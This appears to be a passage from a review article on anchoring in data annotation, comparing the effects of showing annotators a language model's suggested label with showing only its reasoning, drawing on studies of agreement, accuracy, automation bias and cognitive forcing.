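# Showing annotators a language model's reasoning instead of its label: effects on anchoring in data labelling

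## How model help is used in annotation, and what anchoring is

Data annotators label texts, images or other items according to written guidelines. They decide, for instance, whether a message is a complaint, whether a post is hate speech, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use these labels to train and test AI systems. Many projects now give annotators a language model's label to review. This can save time, but it also pulls annotators towards the model's label, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One proposed remedy is to show annotators the model's reasoning about an item but hide its label, so that they can weigh the reasoning without seeing an answer to copy.

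### What annotators do and why their labels matter

Annotators usually work from a codebook, a guide that lists the possible labels and the rules for choosing among them. Their labels become the "gold standard" for a task, which developers use both to train programs and to evaluate them, as Berzak, Huang and colleagues noted in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). A model trained on these labels therefore learns any systematic error in them, and testing can miss the error because the test labels contain it too.

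Chatbots depend on annotators too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rank a model's outputs, and developers combine the rankings where several people ranked the same output. Developers then use the result to build a reward model, which can score any output, and adjust the chatbot so that its outputs score higher. Safety classifiers and benchmarks also rely on human judgements, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Some of this work is now expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models.

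Annotators often disagree, so projects collect several labels per item and combine them into one, most often by majority vote. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had five annotators read each excerpt from a set of community conversations, and counted a theme as present if at least three of the five had selected it. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators judged each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

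A three-to-two vote and a five-to-none vote produce the same label, so the final dataset does not show how close the vote was. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) gives the example of a statement that 40% of Arabic speakers find offensive and 60% do not. A majority vote labels it "not hate speech" and leaves no record of the 40%. This practice rests on the assumption that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews research that challenges this assumption, including Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as more people rate the pair.

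*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that individual annotators can differ in a consistent way. Two trained experts used the same codebook to label messages that people had sent to AI companions. They agreed on how intimate a message was for only 34.8% of items. The researchers then tuned a model's instructions to each expert separately. Instructions tuned to the first expert matched 75.2% of that expert's labels not used for tuning and 41.0% of the second's. Instructions tuned to the second expert matched 71.4% of that expert's labels and 51.4% of the first's. The shared test set had only 35 items, but if the experts had differed only through random slips, instructions tuned to one expert would not have matched that expert's labels better than the other's.

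### Cohen's kappa

Projects measure agreement because consistent labels suggest that annotators have understood the guidelines in the same way. The plain percentage of matching labels is a poor measure, since some matches happen by luck. Two people who choose at random between two labels will match half the time; with three labels, a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

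κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items to which two annotators give the same label, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each used the labels at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative below that.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 of them and both choose "request" for 50, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.70. One annotator labels 30 utterances as statements and 70 as requests, and the other labels 40 as statements and 60 as requests. Chance agreement is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This means the annotators reached roughly a third of the agreement attainable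 beyond chance. The correction for chance is larger when one label dominates. If both annotators call 95% of utterances statements, chance agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance.

Annotators can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare such annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice and so agree on a false account. Kappa's correction for chance also treats the annotators as independent. If both have just read the same suggestion, their labels may match because of it, and that agreement still raises kappa.

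### The forms of help

An annotator might have to label the sentiment of "At least the train was only ten minutes late today" as positive, negative or neutral. The sentence can be read as relief or as a complaint about a line that usually runs even later, and a strict reader might call it a neutral report of a delay. The table shows six versions of the annotator's screen, ordered from least to most leading.

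| Form of help | What the annotator sees besides the sentence and the guidelines |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Evidence | The words "at least", "only" and "late" in colour, or the same passenger's message from the day before: "Forty minutes late again" |
| Reasoning without the label | "'Late' reports a fault in the service. 'At least' and 'only' compare today with worse days, which may signal relief or weary sarcasm. The guidelines ask about the speaker's attitude, not about the event." |
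| Suggested label | "Suggested label: negative", above an empty answer form |
| Label with reasoning | "Suggested label: negative. 'At least' and 'only' imply that longer delays are normal, so the speaker is complaining." |
| Pre-filled label | An answer form with "negative" already selected, which the annotator confirms or changes |

The order reflects how much of an answer is on the screen and how little the annotator has to do to accept it. It is not a measured ranking of influence, and a good argument might well sway annotators more than a label alone. Even a display that only highlights evidence can favour one reading, for example by colouring "late" and leaving "at least" in black.

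*ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) shows annotators a model's reasoning without its predicted label. The model analyses each utterance, identifying hedges, intensifiers, indirect complaints and the boundaries between neighbouring labels. How well this hides the label depends on the wording. The reasoning in the table does not settle on a label, but if it ended with "and the complaint outweighs the relief", any reader could name the missing label.

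Schroeder and colleagues tested several of the stronger forms of help in one experiment and described them as a sliding scale. Some annotators saw a list of labels after the words "Suggested tags:", others saw the same list after "Suggested tags from AI:", and others still saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the answer form. Highlighting removes most of the work of reading a text suggestion and transferring it to each answer. Yuan and colleagues cite Lapras as a system that provides explanations with its labels. A model produces both, and a second program picks out probable errors for people to relabel.

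Pre-filled labels are routine in annotation. Yuan and colleagues list Label Studio, Prodigy and Doccano among the tools that can fill in a model's labels for experts to accept or edit. Older work calls this pre-annotation, and it predates today's language models by decades. The builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, reported in 1993 that correcting a program's output was faster than starting from nothing and gave more consistent labels. Berzak and colleagues, who studied the same method, added a hash sign to every pre-filled line and required reviewers to delete it to approve the line, so that nobody could approve one by doing nothing.

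Annotators are usually given a model's suggestions to help them work faster. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts worked through interview transcripts at 225 words a minute with topics suggested by a model and 96 without, but their choices also moved towards the model's.

### Anchoring

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people estimated percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get an arbitrary number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 when the starting number was 10 and 45 when it was 65, so a 55-point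 difference in starting numbers led to a 20-point difference in median estimates. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on a number they produced themselves. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the results to students multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting too little from that partial result. An annotator's own first label might similarly act as an anchor, which matters for any procedure that asks for a label before offering help.

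In annotation, anchoring is the influence of a previously seen answer on a person's later judgement. Any movement towards the wheel's number was a mistake because the number carried no information, but a model's label usually does, so a sensible person should give it some weight.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard measure of how much advice changes a numerical estimate, the weight of advice: (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). A pathologist who first judges that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees a program's figure of 40% and settles on 30%, has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means that the person adopted it outright. When the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate, a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable, so a shift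 towards the model does not by itself prove a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice.

### From numbers to categories

An annotator who hesitates between "positive" and "negative" cannot answer 30% of the way along. The pull has to appear as a change in how often people choose the model's label. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give a formula for choices between two options. A person combines the item itself, the AI's output and any prior expectation, each raised to a power that stands for its weight:

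odds = (odds from the item)^α × (odds from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

In a fully rational decision all three powers equal 1. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1.

In an invented example, an annotator starts with no expectation about the train sentence, and its wording favours "negative" by 2 to 1. The model labels it "positive", and the model's record justifies odds of 1.5 to 1 for that label. If β, the weight the annotator puts on the model's label, is 1, the odds are 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33 to 1 for "negative", and the annotator keeps that label. If β is 2, the odds are 2 / 1.5², or about 0.89 to 1, and the annotator switches to "positive".

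Nobody can observe β directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measure how often people agree with the AI on items where they have reason to answer differently. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, then showed them an AI prediction with each of 36 further cases. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with ten seconds per case and 67% of the time with 25 seconds. But no group judged these cases without a prediction, so the experiment cannot separate mistakes caused by the AI from those people would have made anyway.

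Annotation studies can make that comparison by giving the same items to annotators who see no suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions change people's answers, as did Berzak and colleagues for grammatical labels. Majority vote can enlarge the shift. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of calling the train sentence negative when working alone, and a suggestion raises this to 60%. With five annotators deciding separately, the chance that "negative" wins the vote rises from about 32% to about 68%, a change of about 37 points compared with 20 for each annotator.

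### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Automation bias concerns the source of an answer, whereas anchoring concerns having seen an answer at all. The wheel of fortune anchored people even though it had no authority. Automation bias can also occur when no answer is shown, as when a moderator overlooks an abusive post because the filter did not flag it. Comparing "Suggested tags" with "Suggested tags from AI" helps separate the two effects, since only the stated source changes.

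Anchoring and automation bias overlap when someone accepts a wrong suggestion from a machine, and some researchers treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues measured them separately. They had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. They measured automation bias by how often wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate, which happened in about 7% of cases. They measured anchoring by the weight of the AI's estimate in the expert's final one, which was close to the weight of the expert's own first estimate. The experts still performed better overall with the AI than without it, since an anchor that is usually right can improve the average result even if it causes some errors.

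Overreliance and underreliance describe outcomes. Overreliance means following the model where it is wrong, so that the person does worse than without help, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it where it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the desirable middle as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the two concepts go back to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997.

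To detect over-reliance or under-reliance, a researcher needs the person's first answer, the model's answer, the final answer and the correct answer. Suppose the train sentence is negative under the guidelines, because a softened complaint is still a complaint. An annotator who switched from "negative" to a suggested "positive" has over-relied, while one who kept an initial "positive" despite a suggested "negative" has under-relied. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the first answer already matched the suggestion, researchers can't infer anything about reliance, because the person may simply have held the same view.

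If the guidelines do not determine a sentence's label, there is no correct label, so overreliance has no clear meaning. Anchoring is still well defined, because researchers can compare the answers of people who saw a suggestion with those of people who did not.

### Chain-of-thought text

The reasoning that annotators see is often chain-of-thought text, the step-by-step working that a language model writes on the way to an answer. Developers first wanted it because it improves the model's performance on problems that take several steps. It helps because the model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so working written before the label can affect which label follows.

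An explanation that comes after the label cannot have affected it. The model writes the explanation as a continuation of text that already includes the label, and its task is now to make that label look reasonable. For the train sentence, it could defend "positive" by pointing to the relief in "at least" and "only", or "negative" by pointing out that the same words imply worse delays on other days. Both explanations would read well, and neither would show that the model had weighed the other label.

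Reasoning written before the label may also be an inaccurate record of how the model reached it, because the model may favour a label from the start and write reasoning that fits. Annotators cannot always tell whether the reasoning was written before or after the label. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava describe their explanations as both chain-of-thought reasoning and "post-hoc reasoning generation" in the same paper. In either case, the model selects which words of the sentence to discuss and how much importance to give them, and annotators still see that selection when the label is hidden.

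## Showing annotators a suggested label

Supporters of suggested labels expect them to make annotators faster and more consistent, and also more accurate where the model is better at the task than the annotators are. Accuracy is the hardest of these gains to establish, because an annotator who sensibly accepts a good model's labels and one who anchors on them can submit the same labels.

### Time and cost

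Suggestions usually save time. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), annotators did aspect-based sentiment analysis, which means recording a writer's opinion of each feature of a product or service separately. They averaged 34.8 seconds per example alone and 24.2 seconds with a language model's suggestions, a saving of about 30%. The comparison used only eight pairs of averages, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). *AnnoABSA* also lists savings that other researchers measured, including 36% for X-ray images and 73% for propaganda in tweets. It lists a saving of about half for factual claims too, but that came from a different arrangement, in which nearly half the items could keep GPT-4's labels without human review.

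People can save time even when they reject many of the suggestions. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who extract the details of events from news reports. The experts kept 60% of the details a model had extracted, and the work took 25% less time.

The gain in speed can vary a lot between people. Choi and colleagues averaged the speeds of only three policy experts, because interruptions made the fourth expert's timings unusable. One of the three went from 110 words a minute without help to 130 with it, and another went from 87 to 330. The experts read different interviews with and without help, so some of the difference in their gains may come from the documents.

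Suggested labels can also let cheaper annotators do specialist work. In a thesis that covers extracting carbon emissions figures from company documents, Jacob Beck concludes that having non-experts check a model's labels can substantially reduce the need for domain experts.

### Agreement and accuracy

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, tested whether suggestions help people whose only training is the guidelines. Twenty-one social science students read German tweets and labelled each one as supporting the government's pandemic measures, opposing them, mentioning them neutrally ("comment") or having nothing to do with them ("unrelated"). Seven students saw no suggestions. Seven saw labels suggested by a small language model, a German version of BERT, trained on 200 tweets that four experts had labelled.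 The last seven started with the same model, but in the second round the researchers kept retraining it on each student's own answers.

The researchers scored everyone on 60 tweets that experts had labelled. They used Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, to measure agreement.

| Group | Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | .48 | .71 |
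| Fixed model | .78 | .91 |
| Retrained model | .65 | .83 |

These gains are large, but the researchers took the 60 tweets from the 200 they had used to train the model. As a result, the fixed model's suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time, and the students who saw them would have scored higher on the 60 tweets by accepting every one. On tweets held out of its training, the model was right only 68% of the time, slightly less often than a student working alone. The experiment therefore shows that near-perfect suggestions help novices, but it doesn't show whether the less accurate suggestions they would get on new tweets would also help.

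Tilman Beck and colleagues also checked whether students were trusting the model too much. Students with the fixed model accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, while those with the retrained model accepted 68% and 69%. Students also made many corrections, including 99 from "comment" to "unrelated". These were often for tweets such as one about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip, where the word "measures" had probably caused the wrong suggestion. The researchers concluded that the students had stayed critical.

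A stable acceptance rate rules out steadily growing trust but not anchoring, because students who leaned towards the suggestions from the first tweet to the last would also have a stable rate. The totals for the new tweets hint that the suggestions influenced students. Those with the fixed model chose "comment" for 41.5% of the new tweets, against 34.6% for students working alone, and "comment" was the suggestion that students most often had to correct. With seven students in a group, individual differences could account for part of this difference. The researchers also removed one student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion, which made the dataset cleaner but excluded the clearest case of overreliance.

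Models have improved since then, and some now label more accurately than the people they assist. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites one comparison in which ChatGPT-3.5 beat crowdworkers but not trained annotators, and another in which GPT-4 beat both. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, a model was consistently more accurate than trainee linguists and about as accurate as a senior researcher. But agreement was too low for either the human or the model labels to be reliable training data, and none of the human annotators was a native English speaker.

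Such results do not carry over from one task to another. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that GPT-4's labels were generally good but that their quality varied significantly between tasks, even within one dataset. The errors may also be hard to spot. Some practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that AI annotators made fewer errors than people but that these errors were often harder to explain. Reviewers who cannot predict where a model will err have to check every label with equal care.

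Models seem particularly useful for finding what people overlook. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labelled texts in several languages for what they reveal about the speaker, such as sex or a vegetarian diet. The labels they applied were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but they often found only about half of the texts that should have had a given label. That figure probably overstates how much they missed in general, because it comes from items on which they and the model had disagreed. The model found some of the texts they had missed, including an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. Its output appeared only after annotators had given a first answer, so the benefit did not depend on showing them a label from the start.

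Another refinement is to have the model explain its labels and to show people only the doubtful ones. Megagon Labs, which makes the annotation tool MEGAnno, summarises a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues that tried both. A separate program, the verifier, scored each label using 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation, and people relabelled the items with the lowest scores. The verifier was better at finding wrong labels than a standard measure of the model's uncertainty.

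Wang and colleagues also compared showing relabellers no help, the model's label, or the label with its explanation. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, people were most accurate with both the label and the explanation. On a task about a writer's stance, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. More help made people more accurate when the model was right, but seeing a wrong label made them less accurate, and adding an explanation neither lessened nor worsened that effect. This is a problem for the design because the verifier picks out the labels most likely to be wrong, which are the ones that make people less accurate. A project could keep the verifier and hide the label from relabellers.

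### Suggestions where there is no single right answer

Schroeder and colleagues studied a more subjective task, labelling themes in excerpts from community conversations. They used 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccination, and 200 from Boston conversations held before the city's 2021 mayoral election. Annotators marked every theme that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines, from a list of 20 for New York or 41 for Boston. For New York, one group saw no suggestions, and three groups each saw GPT-4's labels in a different format: as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or already highlighted in the answer form. A fifth group saw labels from Llama 3.1, an openly available model, as plain text. For Boston, the researchers compared only two conditions, GPT-4's labels as text and no suggestions.

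Five annotators in each group labelled each excerpt, and nobody worked in more than one group. The abstract of the published paper gives 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, while another version gives 410 annotators. The figure of 350 matches the design, in which seven groups each labelled 200 excerpts five times and each person labelled 20 excerpts.

The researchers had predicted that suggestions would make people faster, but they made people slower. For New York, annotators averaged 54.3 seconds per excerpt without help, 78 with text suggestions, 78.8 with text attributed to AI, and 66.2 with highlighted labels. The comparison is not quite fair, because annotators with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were after each excerpt. But there was plausibly less time to save on this task than on those with large savings. A suggestion makes it quicker to choose and enter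 an answer, but the annotator still has to read the excerpt, and now the suggestions as well. Highlighted labels, which need no copying, added less time than text.

Annotators who had help with the New York excerpts reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than those who did not, but their understanding did not measurably improve. The researchers had mixed in test questions with widely agreed answers, and annotators failed 11.6% of them overall, with no significant difference between groups. These questions tested only a basic grasp of the task, so they could not show whether annotators were reading the harder excerpts less carefully.

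The labels changed a great deal. The table shows the share of the model's labels that annotators also chose for the New York excerpts. The column for annotators without suggestions compares their labels with GPT-4's.

| Annotators who had to choose a label for it to count | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions | Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
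| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting GPT-4's labels. Pre-filling had its clearest effect on unanimity. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, 38% of them were chosen by all five annotators, compared with 8% when annotators had no help. Attributing the suggestions to AI made little difference. Annotators rated them about equally helpful and took almost the same time with and without the attribution. This suggests that the influence came mostly from seeing an answer rather than from deference to a machine, although crowdworkers may well have guessed that unattributed suggestions came from AI.

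A change of this size can alter a researcher's conclusions. Without help, annotators identified data as a reason for people's vaccine decisions in only 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive. With text suggestions from GPT-4, they identified it in 19, making it tied for the second most common.

### Why the model's measured performance rose

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the annotators' majority labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also majority labels) and recall (the share of the majority labels that the model also assigned).

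F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 rose from .47 when scored against the labels of annotators who had worked alone to .79 when scored against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from .44 to .79 in the same comparison.

The second score is circular because the model's suggestions influenced the reference it was scored against. The researchers had collected each model's labels once, so both tests scored the same labels and only the reference changed. Suppose that GPT-4 gives the label "basing decisions on data" to 20 excerpts, and that unaided annotators give it to 10, six of which are also on GPT-4's list. Precision is 6/20, recall is 6/10 and F1 is .40. Now suppose that other annotators see GPT-4's list, accept 14 of its 20 excerpts and add two of their own. Precision is 14/20, recall is 14/16 and F1 nearly doubles, to about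 .78.

The results follow this pattern. The score for a label about trust and relationships rose from .28 to .82, while the score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at .81, because people had largely agreed with GPT-4 on that label without seeing suggestions.

These results don't prove that .47 was the correct score. Unaided annotators may have missed themes that GPT-4 correctly identified, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* missed attributes, in which case the suggestions would have improved the reference. We can't tell from this experiment, because it has no set of correct labels apart from the annotators' own. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, but that could come from shared skill or shared habits.

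Projects can avoid the problem by collecting some labels from people who have seen no model output. *EduPanel* (2026) studies an AI system that scores teaching videos. A researcher set the correct scores after reading material that included the AI's commentary, so the study also compares the AI with the average of ratings that 12 experts gave before they saw any AI output.

### Experts

Experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. Tilman Beck and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which pre-annotation did not measurably bias expert annotators. But suggestions did influence the four policy experts in the study by Choi and colleagues. They assigned topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India, one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured with kappa, averaged .44 without suggestions and .72 with them.

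The four experts' scores changed by very different amounts. One rose from .29 to .84, two others rose by about .19 and .34, and the fourth barely changed, from .60 to .62. The fourth expert's speed rose from 87 words a minute to 330, so in that case the extra speed did not come with a visible shift towards the model. Four people and four interviews are too few to show how much of the variation comes from the person and how much from the text.

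GPT-4's apparent performance rose here as well. Its precision rose from 44% to 71%, and its recall from 58% to 80%, when it was compared with the labels of experts who had seen its suggestions instead of the experts' unaided labels.

Reviewing a list of suggestions does little to help people notice what is missing from it. In an earlier stage of the study, two experts drew up topic lists from the interviews without help and found 14 and 21 topics. The other two were shown GPT-4's list of 22 topics and ended with 14 and 12, mostly merging or deleting its topics instead of adding their own. The final list of 20 that all four agreed on included five topics GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly in discussion. Most of these five topics were rare, but civil society advocacy covered about 16% of the material in the first set of interviews.

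### How people handle planted errors

To measure how well people review suggestions, a researcher needs to know which suggestions are wrong. For *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and included errors modelled on those of real systems. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers supply-chain emissions other than those from purchased electricity.) Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect.

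They defined two ways of failing:

- Overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions that the annotator marks as wrong.
- Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that the annotator marks as correct.

Each person reviewed ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have an undercorrection rate of 100%, an overcorrection rate of 0% and an accuracy of 3/7, or 43%. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have the reverse rates and an accuracy of 57%. Undercorrection and overcorrection only loosely resemble overreliance and underreliance, respectively, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the suggestion.

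The experiment varied three things, which gave eight conditions. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Having to type a correction made people less willing to report errors. Jacob Beck and colleagues write in their abstract that this requirement "reduced human engagement" and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. They did accept more, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Accuracy did not differ in a regression that accounted for age, sex, attitudes and other factors. There is no sign that the requirement made people worse at telling right suggestions from wrong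 ones. Their reluctance to report errors is still a reason to make corrections easy in projects where missed errors do more harm than false alarms. The researchers suggest having one group of annotators flag errors and another correct them.

Seeing three wrong suggestions in a row early on had no meaningful effect on how people reviewed the next seven. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because it was small and hard to win, or because people were already doing their best. Much of the difficulty came from needing knowledge that effort could not replace. Participants caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. In another table the suggestion was right, but recognising that took specialist knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity,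 and only 21% of people accepted it.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half later caught more of the planted errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, and only 1,230 of the participants had answered the questions. The experiment also favoured sceptics, because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the model were right nine times out of ten, sceptics would have far more chances to reject a correct label than to fix a wrong one.

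### When following a better model improves labels

If the model is more accurate than the annotator, a shift towards its labels is an improvement, whatever causes the shift. This is the best defence of suggested labels, and it is correct for some tasks. The students who saw near-perfect suggestions labelled more accurately, and so did the people in Wang and colleagues' study on items where the model was right.

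The overall result depends on how often the suggestions are right and how well people review them. If a is the share of correct suggestions, o the overcorrection rate and u the undercorrection rate, then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × (1 − u)

Suppose that annotators correct 60% of a model's errors and wrongly change 10% of its correct labels. If the model is right on 70% of items, their corrections add 18 percentage points of accuracy and their mistakes remove 7, so accuracy rises to 81%. If the model is right on 90%, the same annotators add 6 points and remove 9, so accuracy falls to 87%. In the second case, the annotators may still be more accurate than they would be without the suggested labels, but the model's labels would have been more accurate if left unreviewed.

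The defence that people should follow the model because it is better becomes harder to use as models improve. If the model is better, it is not clear why people should review every label, and a project might do better to send them only the doubtful items, as Wang and colleagues did. The usual reason for having people review every label is to catch the model's errors, but according to the same study, seeing the model's label makes them worse at this.

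A project team also has to know that the model is better. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* recommends checking for every new task whether the model outperforms trained non-experts. This check needs labels, at least for a sample, from people who have not seen the model's answers. If the labels will be used to test the model, such people should label the whole reference set, because even suggestions that improve the labels would make the reference set depend on the model being tested.

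When many annotators see the same suggested label, they tend to share its errors, and average accuracy can hide errors that all point the same way. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people took on a simulated AI's bias. Participants showed little bias when they chose between job candidates without recommendations, but when the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. As with suggested labels, participants reviewed a machine's answer and were free to reject it, although choosing candidates is not annotation.

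The defence is even weaker for subjective tasks. If a dataset is meant to record how people read a text, a model cannot report the annotators' own readings better than they can, so a shift towards the model's label loses information.

There is less evidence about current models. Schroeder and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. Today's models would probably give fewer bad suggestions, but rarer errors may be easier to miss. Jacob Beck and colleagues found no loss of vigilance after three correct suggestions, but their participants reviewed only ten tables each, whereas the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* worked through batches of more than 10,000 texts.

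## Showing reasoning and withholding the label

Withholding the label prevents annotators from copying it. Supporters of showing only the reasoning also expect annotators to examine an item more closely when they have to work out the answer from reasons than when they only have to approve a label. Experiments on other kinds of decisions give this idea some support, but the most encouraging of them used a simulated AI that never made a mistake. Hiding the model's answer also made people much less accurate when they lacked the skill to do a task alone.

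### The argument from cognitive effort

An annotator can accept a suggested label with almost no effort, for example by confirming "negative" on a pre-filled form after barely glancing at a sentence about a late train. Adding an explanation may not change this, because the annotator can skip it and still submit the label.

When the label is withheld, annotators get help only if they read the model's reasoning. Even then, if the reasoning is that "at least" and "only" compare today with worse days, the annotator still has to decide what that comparison implies about the speaker's attitude. The obvious way to decide is to reread the sentence, and supporters expect annotators to notice then if the reasoning doesn't fit it. The final choice is the annotator's own, which matters if the dataset is meant to record human judgement.

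Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, who built an annotation protocol on this idea, think that disagreement on subjective tasks often comes from different readings of subtle cues, not from a poor grasp of the task. If so, pointing out the cues could help even competent annotators. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning tools in general should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that the AI contributes to the person's thinking and the person draws the conclusion.

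The psychological basis for the argument is research on learning. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reviews findings that people learn more when they have to do something with information than when they passively receive it. The closest parallel it cites is a navigation experiment by Dey and colleagues, which compared two displays. Both showed people where they were on a map, and one added an arrow for each turn. People found their way equally well with either display, but those without arrows learned significantly more about their surroundings. A suggested label is like the arrows, because an annotator can follow it without coming to understand the item.

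*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) classes this kind of help as "cognitive forcing", because withholding the recommendation forces people to think about the decision. It also objects that the explanation still concerns only the machine's own decision, and so offers little to someone considering a different option. If a model labels the train sentence "negative", its reasoning may mention only the complaint. An annotator who leans towards "positive" then gets no evidence for that choice from the reasoning, even though the model's label is hidden.

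### The meal experiments

Gajos and Mamykina tested the argument by showing participants pictures and descriptions of two meals and asking which had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one nutritional fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. There were eight facts with three questions each, all in random order. The first question about each fact measured what participants already knew, the second came with help or feedback, and the third measured what they had learned.

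The researchers treated learning as a sign that people had thought about the information, since people learn little from what they do not process. Existing questionnaires about mental engagement were designed mainly for schoolwork and did not suit decisions this brief.

Each participant went through three conditions, with the eight facts divided among them at random. Two of these were the same in every experiment. In one, participants answered alone and then found out only whether they were right. In the other, they also answered alone, but the feedback included a short explanation such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". The remaining condition offered help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, and it differed between experiments:

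- **Recommendation and explanation** (251 people): participants saw both before choosing.
- **Own answer first** (268 people): participants chose, then saw both and could change their answer.
- **Explanation only** (221 people): participants saw the explanation before choosing but never saw a recommendation.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as normalised change, which is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. If p is the share of first questions that the person got right and q is the share of later questions, then

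change = (q − p) / (1 − p) if q is higher than p

change = (q − p) / p if q is lower than p

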